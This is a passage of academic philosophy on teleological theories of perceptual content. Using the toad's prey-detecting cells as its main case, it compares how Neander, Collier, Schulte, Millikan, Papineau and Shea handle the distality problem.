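We can apply this test to a worm that crawls past a toad and makes the toad's T5(2) cells fire. The cells also fire when a small strip of cardboard moves lengthwise past the toad, but they do not fire in the same way when someone drags a worm sideways. The worm therefore sets off the cells in virtue of being a small elongated object that moves along its longest axis, and not in virtue of being a worm.

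The result is the same if G is the property of being food. The cardboard and the distasteful red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* are not food for a toad, but both set off the cells and the prey-catching behaviour. Food with the wrong shape and motion does not set them off. Collier adds that "small and elongated" is only an approximation. The neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed that the cells also respond strongly to moving squares if the sides are no longer than 43 per cent of the width of the toad's snout.

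The test concerns present-day toads, but the functions of their visual systems depend on what natural selection favoured in their ancestors. Neander connects the two by arguing that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The visual systems of ancestral toads were not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. Selection favoured them for responding to a certain shape and motion, because things with that shape and motion were often food.

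Neander's theory allows for misperception, but some philosophers have worried that it allows too little. On her theory, a toad that snaps at cardboard has not misperceived it. An example of an error the theory does allow comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports that a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. These are not small, so on the theory the frog has misperceived them.

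### Why the light pattern comes back

The worm causes the cells to fire through a pattern of light at the toad's eye. Neander's test does not exclude this pattern from the content, because the test compares two properties of a single event. The light's arrival is a different event from the worm's passing, and it causes the firing because of its own properties.

The appeal to past selection does not exclude the retinal pattern either. The toad's visual system responds to objects by responding to light, so its response to light is not a by-product, as the thumping of the heart is. If ancestral systems had not responded to such patterns, they would not have responded to prey. Neander accepted this consequence, reasoning in a passage that Balthazar quotes that when selection favours a system for achieving one thing by means of another, it favours the system for both.

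Functions often come in such chains. Neander gave the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin. It took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes live on higher ground and reach better pasture, and selection favoured it for all of these effects. Similarly, the toad's visual system has the functions of responding to small elongated moving objects, to the light patterns they produce, and to the retinal activity that follows. So far, the firing of the T5(2) cells could be about any of these.

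### The distality principle

Neander's solution was to add a condition called the distality principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the firing is about the object and not the light pattern if selection favoured responding to the pattern because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Garson puts the principle in terms of information. If the light pattern carries information about the object, and the object carries none about the pattern, the object is the content. In *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) summarise the principle as the rule that a state has only the most distal of the contents the rest of the theory allows.

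The principle makes a difference when a toad watches a bar move across a video screen. The light pattern reaches the retina, but no small elongated object is moving in front of the toad. If the firing is about the pattern, it is correct, but on Neander's principle it is presumably mistaken.

The informational version depends on a particular definition of "carries information". Suppose we watch a toad for 100 short periods. An object of the right kind passes in 10 of them and produces the light pattern in 8 of those 10. Shadows produce the pattern in 2 of the other 90. The probability of the object is then 0.1 overall and 0.8 given the pattern. The probability of the pattern is also 0.1 overall and 0.8 given the object. If carrying information means changing a probability, the object carries as much information about the pattern as the pattern does about the object, so Neander has no asymmetry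 to use.

Dretske's stricter definition, which requires certainty, does not provide the asymmetry Neander needs either. In this example, neither event makes the other certain. If we leave out the shadows, the pattern makes the object certain but not the reverse, as she would want. But if we keep the shadows and every passing object produces the pattern, the object makes the pattern certain but not the reverse. The direction of the asymmetry would depend on how often the toad's surroundings produce each kind of mismatch.

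Neander avoids this by defining information causally, so that one event carries information about another if the second caused the first. Collier emphasises that she means one particular event causing another, not a general regularity. When an object produces the pattern, the pattern therefore carries information about the object, but the object carries none about the pattern, because the pattern did not cause it. When a shadow produces the pattern, the pattern carries no information about any such object. Neander said that she could drop the word "information" and speak only of causes.

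This makes the asymmetry reliable, but the asymmetry also extends further back than the worm. The worm's hatching helped to cause its presence, so in this causal sense the worm carries information about its hatching, and not the reverse. The rest of the theory therefore has to exclude hatchings as candidates. Collier reports that Neander excluded the ambient light falling on the worm because the cells are not sensitive to it as such. Excluding the hatching on the ground that the cells also fire at cardboard, which never hatched, would lead to a problem. The same kind of reasoning would exclude the object, since the cells would also fire if the right light pattern reached the eye with no object there.

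The version about means and ends does better here. Responding to worms was not a means of responding to hatchings, because a toad gained nothing from a hatching except the worm in front of it. However, this reply relies on the fact that the toad eats the worm. Neander otherwise uses such facts to explain why a sensitivity evolved, not to fix the content.

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga also question whether the principle is consistent with Neander's basic idea, while Schulte argues that it is. Collier calls it "a bit ad hoc" and sees no reason to adopt it except that the theory needs it. This seems too harsh, since biologists already distinguish means from ends among functions. For example, a heart pumps blood by contracting, not the other way around. But Collier is right that this distinction does not explain why the content should be the end rather than the means.

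### Red insects and potassium

Schulte's main objection is that the principle sometimes selects something too remote. He imagines toads that need potassium and snap at certain insects only when potassium has turned them red. As Garson explains the objection, the toad's visual system plausibly has the function of responding to redness and also to potassium. The insect's redness carries information about the potassium that caused it, but the potassium carries none about the redness. So the principle implies that the toad's state means that something rich in potassium is there, not that something red is there. The means-end version gives the same result, since responding to redness is the toads' means of responding to potassium.

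This result conflicts with Neander's view that perceptual states of this kind represent surface properties, such as shape, motion and colour, and not hidden ones. Garson thinks Neander could either change the distality principle or accept that perceptions can be about hidden properties.

Accepting hidden properties as contents would weaken Neander's case against Millikan, on whose theory the frog's state means *frog food*. Neander had argued that this conflicts with mainstream vision science, which holds that the brain represents an object's surface features first and works out its deeper properties from them. If a single state in the toad's brain responds to the red insect and means *potassium-rich*, the toad represents the potassium without having represented the colour. Neander's theory would then face the same objection, though only in cases where the hidden property causes the surface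 one. A worm's nutritional value does not cause its shape, so the T5(2) firing would still not mean *food*.

Changing the principle is no easier, because a rule that selects the nearer of two candidates would select redness over potassium but also the light pattern over the insect. Neander needs a rule that traces the causes back from the eye to the insect's surface and stops there. Schulte's own theory adds conditions meant to do this.

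A defender of Neander could also try to answer the objection with the counterfactual test. An insect painted red would set off the toad's state even if it contained no potassium, and a potassium-rich insect painted green would not. So the insect sets off the state because it is red, and the toad's visual system does not have the function of responding to potassium as such.

But we can say the same of the insect and the light. A red speck projected into the toad's eye would set off the state without an insect, and an insect in the dark would not set it off. The defence therefore works only if the test applies to two properties of one object but never to two successive links in a causal chain. Potassium and redness can be described either way, so the test excludes the potassium if we treat them as two properties of one object, but not if we treat them as links in a chain.

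Schulte argues that real perceptions, including smells, may raise the same problem. The molecules that reach an animal's nose usually come from something farther away, such as a rotting fruit. The distality principle presumably implies that a state that evolved to detect the fruit through the molecules is about the fruit, but it is at least as natural to say that the animal smells an odour in the air.

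### A function to covary

Collier proposes dropping the requirement that a state's content must cause it. On his probabilistic version of the theory, a state is about whatever the sensory system has the function of making it covary with. Two things can covary without either causing the other. For example, a barometer's needle moves before a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

The table shows what each version implies about the firing of the toad's T5(2) cells.

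| Candidate content | Does the visual system have the function of responding to it? | Does it remain after the distality principle? | Does the firing have the function of covarying with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light pattern at the eye | yes | no | yes |
| Small elongated moving object | yes | yes | yes |
| Food | no | no | yes |

Collier welcomes the result that the firing covaries by function with both the moving object and food. In his view the firing has both contents, and each explains something different. The shape and motion explain the workings of the toad's visual circuit, in which some cells excite the T5(2) cells and others inhibit them. Food explains why snapping is appropriate for the toad. Collier compares this to a person who sees a barometer fall and takes an umbrella. The needle's position explains why the person expects rain, but we also need to mention the rain to explain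 why the person takes the umbrella.

Todd Ganson gives another reason to prefer covariation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that animals judge distance partly from cues that correlate with an object's distance but have no causal connection to it. A theory that requires a state's content to cause the state has trouble explaining how such perceptions can be about distance.

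But the first row of the table is a serious problem for Collier's version. The firing covaries with the light pattern, selection favoured this covariation too, and no asymmetry in covariation excludes the pattern. To exclude it, Collier instead uses Dretske's notion of *channel conditions*, the conditions between a source of information and its receiver that add nothing new or relevant. The wires between a car's tank and its fuel gauge are an example. Collier thinks the lighting between a worm and a toad is another, and that no reasonable biologist would want to model it.

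This works for conditions that stay the same, such as an intact wire or steady daylight. But the light pattern at the eye changes whenever the object does, as the current in the wire changes with the petrol in the tank. We learn nothing relevant from the pattern beyond what we learn from the object. But once we know the pattern, the object makes no further difference to the probability that the cells will fire, so we could equally say that the object adds nothing. Collier's appeal to biologists' interests does not settle this. His account of the toad's visual circuit, taken from Ewert, begins with cells in the retina, so by his standard retinal activity has a claim to be a third content.

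### Properties that no ancestor met

If a function depends on what ancestors responded to, it is unclear how an animal can perceive anything new. David Hume imagined a person who has seen every shade of blue except one. The corresponding case for Neander's theory is a shade that no ancestor ever saw. A perceiver's visual system cannot have the function of responding to that shade, or to the light it reflects, so there are no candidates to which the distality principle could apply.

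A newly invented paint could, under a certain lamp, produce exactly the retinal pattern that ripe fruit produced in our ancestors' eyes. On Neander's theory, our perception would then be about the surface colour of the fruit, and we would misperceive the paint. If the perception were about the retinal pattern, it would be correct, as it was for our ancestors.

Neander answers the general problem by proposing that some sensory systems have the function of producing *analogs* of things outside, which are series of inner states whose similarities and differences mirror those of an outer series. A state can then get its content from its place in the series, even if that state never occurred during evolution. In their 2019 review of the book, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget object that a place in the series does not fix a unique content. They imagine a system for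 detecting acceleration with five possible states, of which evolution has given contents to the first, second and fifth. Neander allows the inner series to stretch or compress the distances in the outer one, so the third and fourth states could be assigned accelerations in many ways.

The appeal to analogs also does not help with colours. Our perceptions of red and violet are more alike than either is like our perception of yellow, but the corresponding *reflectances*, the proportions of light that surfaces reflect at each wavelength, are not related in this way. Neander accepted the mismatch, so on her theory colour perceptions have to get their contents from response functions alone. She called Hume's case "too far-fetched to worry us", but Mendelovici and Bourget think it quite likely that we see colours our ancestors never encountered, such as some neon ones.

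Being an analog does not determine which link in the chain a state is about either. If a series of inner states mirrors the sizes of objects at a given distance, it also mirrors the sizes of their retinal images, since at that distance a larger object casts a larger image. Neander therefore needs the distality principle here as well. As Mendelovici and Bourget present the theory, a state in such a series is about the most distal item it is an analog of.

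## Perceptual constancy as a condition on distal content

To replace Neander's distality principle, Peter Schulte appeals to perceptual constancy, an animal's ability to keep perceiving an object in the same way while its retinal image changes a great deal.

His example, which Balthazar quotes, is again the toad. An object 1 cm high fills 2 degrees of the toad's view from far away and 32 degrees up close, and the toad's T5(2) cells normally fire in both cases. By trigonometry, the two distances are about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. At 1.7 cm, a speck only 0.6 mm high would also fill 2 degrees. A visual system that responded only to the size of the image would therefore respond to the distant object and the nearby speck in the same way.

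### Size, lightness and the light at the eye

Constancy mechanisms keep a perception stable while the stimulation varies. Dretske used them to explain why we hear a bell and not the eardrum. Garson gives two examples from vision. A tennis ball seems to stay roughly the same size as it flies towards us, although its retinal image grows quickly. A white sheet of paper looks white in both bright daylight and a dim room, although it sends much more light to the eye in daylight.

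Constancy is hard to achieve because more than one condition in the world affects each stimulus. The size of an image depends on both the size of the object and its distance. The light that a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on it and on its reflectance, the proportion of light that it sends back:

light at the eye = light falling on the surface × reflectance.

White paper with a reflectance of 1 under 3 units of light sends 3 units to the eye, and so does grey card with a reflectance of 0.5 under 6 units. Vision scientists call this an inverse projection problem, because the visual system would have to work out both the reflectance and the illumination from one quantity, the light the surface sends to the eye. It can do this only with other information, such as signs of distance or the light from neighbouring surfaces.

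A theory of content has to define constancy without presupposing content. *Reconsidering perceptual constancy* reports the traditional definition, on which constancies are capacities to *perceive* objective properties of external objects despite varying stimulation. This definition assumes that perceptions are about external objects, but a theory of content has to explain what makes them so. The survey *Perceptual Constancy* gives the textbook definition as just stability in the perceptual response, but a fuel gauge stuck at half full has a stable response too. Schulte (2018) said that a constancy state *tracks* a property such as size by staying the same while the property does, even though the stimulation varies. Presumably the state must also change when the property changes. In *The nature of perceptual constancies*, Schulte (2021) argued that the standard definitions are inadequate and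 built a more general account from typical examples.

Human constancy is also incomplete. *On Perceptual Constancy* reports laboratory findings that perception "tends toward" constancy but usually does not fully attain it for spatial properties or colour. If the state for a certain size occurs with slightly larger objects when they are farther away, no one exact size is present every time it occurs. A theory that relies on constancy must therefore allow approximate contents, such as *about 1 cm high*.

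### Burge on perceiving and reacting

Tyler Burge made constancy a major topic in the philosophy of mind with *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He uses constancy to decide which organisms represent anything at all, and he thinks the magnetic bacterium lacks it. As de Sá Pereira explains the view, an organism without constancies has only sensations, which have no objective significance.

The toad illustrates the connection between constancy and objects. Its response to a worm stays the same while the worm's image on its retina grows from 2 degrees to 32, so it is simpler to explain the response by mentioning the worm than by describing the image. If the response followed the image, describing the image would be enough to explain it.

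Garson lists Kim Sterelny among those who appealed to constancy before Schulte. In a 1995 paper, Sterelny asked whether there is no difference between "organisms that represent their environment and those that merely react to it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he used an argument similar to Burge's against Ruth Millikan's theory.

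Not everyone agrees that constancy makes this difference. De Sá Pereira notes that Ned Block doubts whether genuine perception involves constancies. A more basic worry is that if a response to one pattern of light represents nothing, it is unclear why a response that many patterns can produce should represent something. Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, start from the point that recognising something takes more than responding to it differently from other things, because what we recognise is always some definite item or feature.

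Burge doesn't think constancy can help to explain content in terms of biological functions. An animal that mistakes a shadow for a predator and runs away may come to no harm, so he holds that an inaccurate perception need not involve a failure of any biological function. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, nevertheless combined some of Burge's ideas with a theory based on the functions of the systems that produce perceptions. On this theory, the animal's visual system has failed to perform its function of responding to predators, even if running away did no harm. De Sá Pereira argues that accuracy often helps an animal directly. A tiger stalking a deer has to keep track of it as the distance and the light change, and the tiger would rarely succeed if it perceived the deer inaccurately.

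### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte's 2018 theory keeps Neander's response functions and adds the following conditions, as Garson and Balthazar present them:

1. **Constancy.** A constancy mechanism must produce the state.
2. **Naturalness.** The state is about the most natural of its normal causes, which for Schulte means the least disjunctive.
3. **Immediacy.** If several normal causes are equally natural, the state is about the most immediate one, which is the one nearest to the perceiver in the causal chain.

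A *normal cause* of a state is a cause of the type that triggered it on the past occasions that led natural selection to favour the system. Schulte adds that this type of cause must have been present on all of those occasions. The table shows how the theory deals with each rival in the toad's case, including the imaginary toads that snap at insects reddened by potassium.

| What the state might be about | Was it always present? | Which condition excludes it? |
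|---|---|---|
| One retinal pattern, such as a 2-degree image | no | constancy |
| One or another of many retinal patterns | yes | naturalness |
| The potassium that turned an insect red | yes | immediacy |
| The worm, or the red insect, as the toad sees it | yes | none |

A single retinal pattern fails as the content because ancestral toads caught worms at many distances, so the size of the image varied. The disjunction of all these patterns was always present, but it is much less natural than the worm's size and shape. Immediacy rules out the potassium, and it would also rule out the worm's hatching, which caused trouble for Neander's principle. For smell, immediacy would presumably select the odour in the air over the fruit that gave it off.

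The order of the conditions matters. If Schulte applied immediacy before naturalness, his account would select the disjunction of retinal patterns, because the patterns are nearer to the perceiver than the worm is.

But applying naturalness before immediacy causes trouble in the case of the insects. Garson takes *red speck* and *potassium-rich snack* to be equally natural on Schulte's theory, which leaves the choice to immediacy. Potassium is a chemical element, while surfaces that reflect light in quite different ways can look the same shade of red. So, as Balthazar notes, philosophers who think that colours are physical properties often identify a shade with a disjunction of reflectances. If they are right, potassium is the less disjunctive candidate, and naturalness selects it before immediacy can apply. The toad's state would then be about potassium, the result that Schulte held against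 Neander. Schulte could say that small differences in naturalness do not count, but he would have to explain how large a difference must be to count.

Balthazar raises what he calls a minor objection. Suppose the toad's ancestors only met prey at one distance and in one kind of light, so their visual systems could have compensated for changes but never had to. The same retinal pattern would then have been present on every relevant occasion, so it would be a normal cause just as the worm is. Schulte can avoid this by requiring that the constancy mechanism actually compensated for varying stimulation in the past, and Balthazar assumes this requirement in the rest of his argument.

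### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Garson criticises all three conditions. He regards constancy as a special case of Dretske's idea that several different stimuli can produce one state. In all the standard examples of constancy the stimuli reach a single sense, which Dretske does not require. Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's argument for his own condition, so Garson thinks that it supports only that broader condition.

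He illustrates this with theories of knowledge. Suppose one philosopher argues that knowledge requires true belief, because people can't know what is false or what they do not believe. Another philosopher who thinks knowledge also requires justification cannot argue for this merely by repeating those two reasons.

Garson anticipates the reply that Schulte is only trying to explain perceptions, not states that draw on several senses. He answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal. But Burge's distinction between perceiving and reacting gives Schulte a further reason for his restriction. A burglar alarm that either a door or a window can set off has two routes to one output, yet few people would say that it perceives burglars. Size constancy requires more than two routes to one output, because the response to a 2-degree image must also depend on signs of distance.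 This might be a good reason to require constancy before we call a state a perception, but it does not determine whether the perception is about the worm or about some combination of the image and the signs of distance.

Garson agrees that Schulte's appeal to naturalness gives the right answer but calls it ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to exclude the long disjunction of stimuli. He says Dretske needs no extra principle. This seems too generous to Dretske, who also has to exclude the content *one of the recruited stimuli is present*.

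But naturalness needs a justification. Roche and Sober's comparison of models for the frog gives at most a reason to *believe* that a state responds to flies, and doesn't show that simplicity helps *make* the state about flies.

Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible but denies that solving the distality problem requires it, since he assigns the potassium insects to the property problem. Even if he is right about the insects, a worm's hatching is a separate event from the worm's being in view, and a solution to the distality problem has to exclude the hatching. So Schulte would need the immediacy condition, or something like it, even without the insects.

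In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that Garson's criticisms fail. He also argued that Garson's Dretskean alternative is not viable because it faces an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions".

Dretske's solution depends on an empirical claim about which animals can learn new signs. Also, if a rat learns to go into state R when it smells a snake, its brain has arguably gained the function of responding to that smell, and the content of R might then change each time the rat learns a new sign. Garson appeals to mechanisms that the whole species shares, but this does not explain why functions that an individual gains by learning should not count.

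### Balthazar's two surfaces

Balthazar's main objection is that constancy mechanisms rely on features of the stimulation that stay the same when the object does. Schulte did not discuss how these mechanisms work.

Two surfaces, A and B, lie side by side and fill a perceiver's whole field of view. A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5. At first, light of 6 units falls evenly on both, so A returns 6 units to the eye and B returns 3. Later the light dims to 3 units, so A returns 3 and B returns 1.5. To a perceiver with no constancy mechanism, A would now look roughly middle grey.

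According to an early hypothesis, the visual system avoids this by responding to the region in view that sends the most light to the eye as white, and to other regions in proportion. A sends twice as much light as B both before and after the change, so A looks white and B looks middle grey both times.

This method works only if the light is even and something white is in view. Suppose instead that light of 3 units falls on A and light of 9 units falls on B. A reflects 3 units and B reflects 4.5, so B looks white although it is grey. A is white but looks light grey, because it reflects only two thirds as much light as B.

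| Light on A and on B | Light from A, which is white | Light from B, which is grey | Brightest region | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 3 | A | A |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A | A |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B | B |

The amount of light a region returns does not determine whether it looks white. A returns 3 units in both the second and third rows, but it looks white only in the second. In every row, however, the brightest region looks white. Being the brightest region is a *proximal surrogate* for whiteness, a feature of the stimulation that stays the same when the colour of the surface does, as long as the light is even.

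Suppose that natural selection favoured an animal's visual system because it used this method, and let W be the state that occurs when something looks white to the animal. On all the relevant past occasions, the light was even, a white surface caused W, and the light from that surface was the brightest in view. The white surface and the brightest region are therefore both normal causes of W, and the system seems to have the function of responding to each. Schulte argued that no single type of stimulation is present in all normal situations. In this example, that is true of the absolute amounts of light but not of the relation between them.

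Balthazar offers this simple method as a model of something more general. Nobody thinks human vision uses only this method, which would produce many illusions in natural surroundings. Balthazar points out that theories of colour constancy, from Edwin Land and John McCann's 1971 Retinex theory to recent Bayesian models, describe the visual system as estimating surface colours from features of the stimulation.

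There is a general reason to expect some kind of surrogate, which is that a sensory system has only its stimulation and its own inner condition to work with. If these determine which state occurs, then some feature of them, perhaps a complicated one, must be present whenever the state occurs. In the toad's case, this feature would be a certain relation between image size and the signals that carry information about distance. It screens off the worm from the state, just as a single retinal pattern screened off the dog in Roche and Sober's chain.

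### Is the brightest region less natural than a white surface?

Immediacy can't exclude the brightest region, which is nearer to the perceiver than the surface is. Schulte has to rely on naturalness.

He explains naturalness as not being disjunctive, but *brightest region in view* is not a disjunction. A defender could say that it is unnatural because it is relational. A region is brightest only in comparison with other regions, whereas a surface seems to be white by itself. Balthazar replies that relations can be highly natural, and that metaphysicians often give distance in space and time as an example. He also argues from the chemistry that the causes of colour are themselves relational.

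Many objects have the colour they do because electrons near their surface absorb some of the light. An electron can absorb a photon, a particle of light, only if the photon's energy exactly matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a higher level with room for it. Photons of visible light have energies between about 1.8 and 3.1 electronvolts. If a material's atoms have gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts, the material absorbs light of around those two energies when white light strikes it, and the rest returns to the eye.

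Whether an electron absorbs visible light depends on the gap between its energy and a free level, not on its own energy alone. An electron with an energy of 2 electronvolts absorbs no visible light if the only free level is 4 electronvolts higher, but it absorbs some if a free level is 2 electronvolts higher. The relevant property is therefore something like *being exactly 2 electronvolts below a free level*. Balthazar thinks this is just as relational as *being brighter than the other regions*.

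Reflectance is a surface's disposition to return a certain proportion of light. Surfaces have this disposition for very different reasons, so it may not be a better candidate for a natural property. Some have it because of their electrons' energy gaps, others because of how their molecules vibrate and rotate, and others because structures about as wide as a wavelength of light make some of the light cancel out. Balthazar compares reflectance to fragility, which may come from an irregular arrangement of atoms in one object and from weak bonds between molecules in another. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis argued that properties with such varied bases are relatively unnatural, while Fodor, Antony and Levine disagreed. Balthazar concludes that we have no good reason to regard either reflectance or the electrons' energy gaps as more natural than the surrogate.

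The point about electrons proves less than it seems. By Neander's test, W responds to a surface's reflectance, not its chemistry, because a surface with the same reflectance and different chemistry would look the same. We should therefore compare the surrogate with reflectance. Reflectance has many different bases, but so does being the brightest region, which can result from white paper in even light or a grey card under a spotlight. On this comparison, neither property is clearly more natural than the other.

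Schulte's theory would fail even if the two causes of W were equally natural. Balthazar says that the theory leaves it indeterminate whether W is about the surface or the light, but Schulte's immediacy condition selects the nearer of two equally natural causes. The theory would then imply that W is definitely about the brightest region, and that the grey surface under the stronger light causes no misperception.

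Schulte's best reply is probably that the surrogate is simple only because the visual system's method is simple. A system that also used shadows, highlights and the colours of many neighbouring surfaces would have fewer illusions, but the feature of the stimulation that matched its state for white would be far more complicated. The reflectance of a white surface would be no more complicated. Naturalness could then favour the surface for an animal with sophisticated vision. But an animal that used the simple method would still represent light at its eye, even if white surfaces mattered to it for the same reasons. Schulte would also need a measure of complexity, since a complicated feature need not be disjunctive.

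The reply is more convincing for size than for colour. Daoust's *On Constancy in Spatial Perception* reports that several theorists now deny that colour constancy simply tracks physical properties such as reflectance. If they are right, there may be no single property of surfaces for the theory to select. Being 1 cm high is a simple property, and Balthazar's argument from chemistry does not apply to it. The toad's surrogate for this property combines the size of an image with signals about distance, and that combination seems a much less natural property than a length.

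Someone who thinks W represents the white surface could also point out that the two causes have different consequences. Suppose the animal eats white berries, and W makes it reach for whatever looks white. In even light it gets a berry, but in the uneven light it reaches for a grey pebble that really is in the brightest region. So the animal's ancestors benefited from W because of the berries, and the brightness of the region helped them only when a berry was there. Schulte's theory cannot use this fact to choose between the two contents, because his conditions concern only what causes a state, not what the animal does as a result.

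## Theories that look at how the state is used

Some philosophers think that consequences, such as getting a berry rather than a pebble, determine content. On their theories, a state is about whatever must be true for the behaviour it guides to succeed. Dretske's recruitment theory moved in this direction by relying on the lick that follows when a child reaches for a dog. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea base whole theories on the idea, but explain success differently.

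### What the behaviour needs

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) introduces the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call. This helps if an eagle is coming but not if a cloud is passing, so the call means *eagle*, even if clouds often set it off.

More generally, if a state R leads to behaviour B in a system whose biological purpose is to achieve E, then R is about C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. The same rule applies inside a single animal, where the visual system produces R and the system that controls movement uses it. The rule does not presuppose meaning, because using R as a sign of an eagle only involves acting in a way that suits an eagle's presence, not thinking about eagles.

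This allows a state to be wrong most of the time. A false alarm wastes one glance, while a monkey that misses an eagle may die, so monkeys might do best to call ten times for every real eagle. If clouds cause the false alarms, then on a theory that selects the most probable cause, the call is about clouds. For Papineau, it is still about eagles, because only the true alarms helped the monkeys.

Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind in a 1984 book. She calls the system that responds to a state its *consumer*. On her theory, the state is about the condition that has to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led natural selection to favour it. This condition need not be common, just as fertilising an egg is the function of sperm even though most sperm never do it.

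Since content depends on the consumer, two animals can produce a state in the same way but represent different things. In Millikan's example, a small, swift image on the retina represents a bug for a toad but a passing female for a male hoverfly. Her theory also gives a definite content to the magnetic bacterium's state, for which Dretske had found no clear answer. As the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain, the content depends on how the bacterium uses the pull of its magnets, not on what produces the pull. The bacterium benefits only if the pull leads to water with little oxygen, so the pull represents such water, and a bar magnet that steers the bacterium the wrong way causes an error.

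Papineau adds that in an animal with desires, success means getting what the animal wants. The function of thirst is to get water into the body. So a belief that guides a thirsty monkey to a stream is true if the stream has water, even if the monkey's stomach is failing and the water does it no good. If the stream is dry but the monkey finds a pool on the way, the belief was false even though the monkey got water.

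Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a theory of the simpler processes that underlie beliefs and conscious experience. He begins with *task functions*, which are roughly outcomes that an organism achieves reliably, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and that persist because natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has favoured them. A state is about the condition whose correlation with the state directly explains how the organism achieves the outcome. Unlike Millikan, Shea does not require a separate consumer, so his theory is easier to apply to a brain in which many parts influence one another.

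### Why the retinal pattern drops out

Suppose a toad's T5(2) cells fire and it snaps on 100 occasions. On 90 a worm is there, and on the other 10 an experimenter is pulling a strip of cardboard past. A worm-like pattern reaches the retina every time, so the firing matches the pattern perfectly and the worm imperfectly. But only the 90 snaps at worms feed the toad. The pattern was also present for the 10 failures, so it cannot be what makes a snap succeed.

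The pattern is not necessary for success either. If an electrode made the cells fire in the dark just as a worm crawled into the right place, the toad could catch the worm without any pattern on its retina. Once we know that the toad has snapped and whether a worm was there, learning about the pattern does not change the probability that the toad is fed. In Roche and Sober's chain, the retinal pattern screened off the dog from the brain state, whereas here the worm screens off the pattern from the meal.

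The same argument rules out the long disjunctions and proximal surrogates that caused trouble for Dretske and Schulte, since no feature of the stimulation helps the toad without a worm. It also rules out the worm's hatching, which doesn't affect the meal once the worm is there.

Shea argues from explanation, using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The firing in the frog's eye correlates with the pattern of light on its retina, perhaps more tightly than with flies. This correlation helps explain how the frog catches flies, but only because the pattern correlates with flies. The correlation between the firing and flies explains the catch directly.

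Shea also answers Fodor's objection about flies and little black dots. He argues that selection is a causal process, and that a fly's being small and black does not cause the frog that eats it to survive. One could reply that the frog catches dots, and that this works because dots in its surroundings are probably flies. Millikan answered in 2021 that this is a statistical explanation of the frog's success, and her theory requires a causal one.

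Theories based on use can also give a different answer from theories based on several routes to one object. Shea imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools, almost all of which are in pitcher plants. It finds them by the sight, smell and usual location of the plants. Because these signs all come from the plant, Dretske's reasoning about the rattlesnake would suggest that the frog's state is about the plant. But the frog only needs water, and a pool somewhere else would do just as well, so for Shea the state represents the location of water.

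### Which effect counts as success?

A snap has a series of effects, and the condition for success depends on which one we choose.

| Effect that counts as success | What has to be so |
|---|---|
| The tongue shoots out | nothing outside the toad |
| The toad catches prey | prey is within reach |
| Something fills its stomach | a thing it can swallow is within reach |
| Nutrients enter its blood | the thing is nourishing |
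| The toad survives and breeds | the thing is nourishing and not poisonous, no predator is about to strike, and so on |

These theories face a version of the distality problem, because they have to select one link in the chain of the state's effects. If the link is too early, the state is about nothing in the world, and if it is too late, the state is about anything that might affect the toad's survival, including predators the toad has not noticed.

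Part of Millikan's answer is that a state's content is what must appear in the *most proximate* explanation of its success. The content must also be specific to that state. A firing that makes a frog snap left and one that makes it snap right need prey in different places, but both need air and normal gravity. So the content includes the prey's location but not air or gravity. This leaves open whether the content is *worm* or *food*. Millikan's answer for the frog is *frog food*, because the snap is useful only if it brings in something the frog can live on.

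Papineau uses Neander's idea that a part of the body has a *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but its own job is to pump blood, which it may still do if the lungs fail. A toad's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the prey, even if the toad cannot swallow or digest it. The toad's neural firing is therefore about prey, not about stomach filler or nutrients. Papineau cannot appeal to a desire for prey, because he thinks frogs have no general decision-making system in which desires could play a part. Different information guides their snapping and their avoidance of obstacles, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one without the other.

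In 2003, Papineau accepted that the firing also belongs to a larger system for feeding the toad, and concluded that its content was indeterminate. He now argues that the firing belongs to the prey-catching part of that system, because the system first divides into prey-catching and swallowing parts, and the firing appears only when we divide the prey-catching part further.

But we could divide the prey-catching part again, into a part that locates prey and a part that aims the tongue. The aiming part seems to perform its function if the tongue reaches the place that the firing indicates, whether or not anything is there. If success depended on that part's specific function, the firing would no longer be about prey. Papineau therefore needs a reason to stop at the system that contains the firing and not go on to the part that responds to it.

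Shea excludes survival and reproduction because saying that an outcome promotes fitness only restates that selection favoured it, without explaining why. He also excludes air, gravity and the absence of poison because good causal explanations do not list every condition whose failure might have prevented the effect. He excludes *thing worth eating* for the frog because the frog has other states that help it catch other kinds of food, and giving them all the same content would hide what each contributes.

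That leaves *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and Shea thinks there is no fact about which is correct. He accepts this because he expects simple systems to have less definite contents than human thoughts. But his case for excluding the other candidates is only as strong as his claims about causal explanation, and he does not offer a general theory of causal explanation.

### The red sun and the hunters

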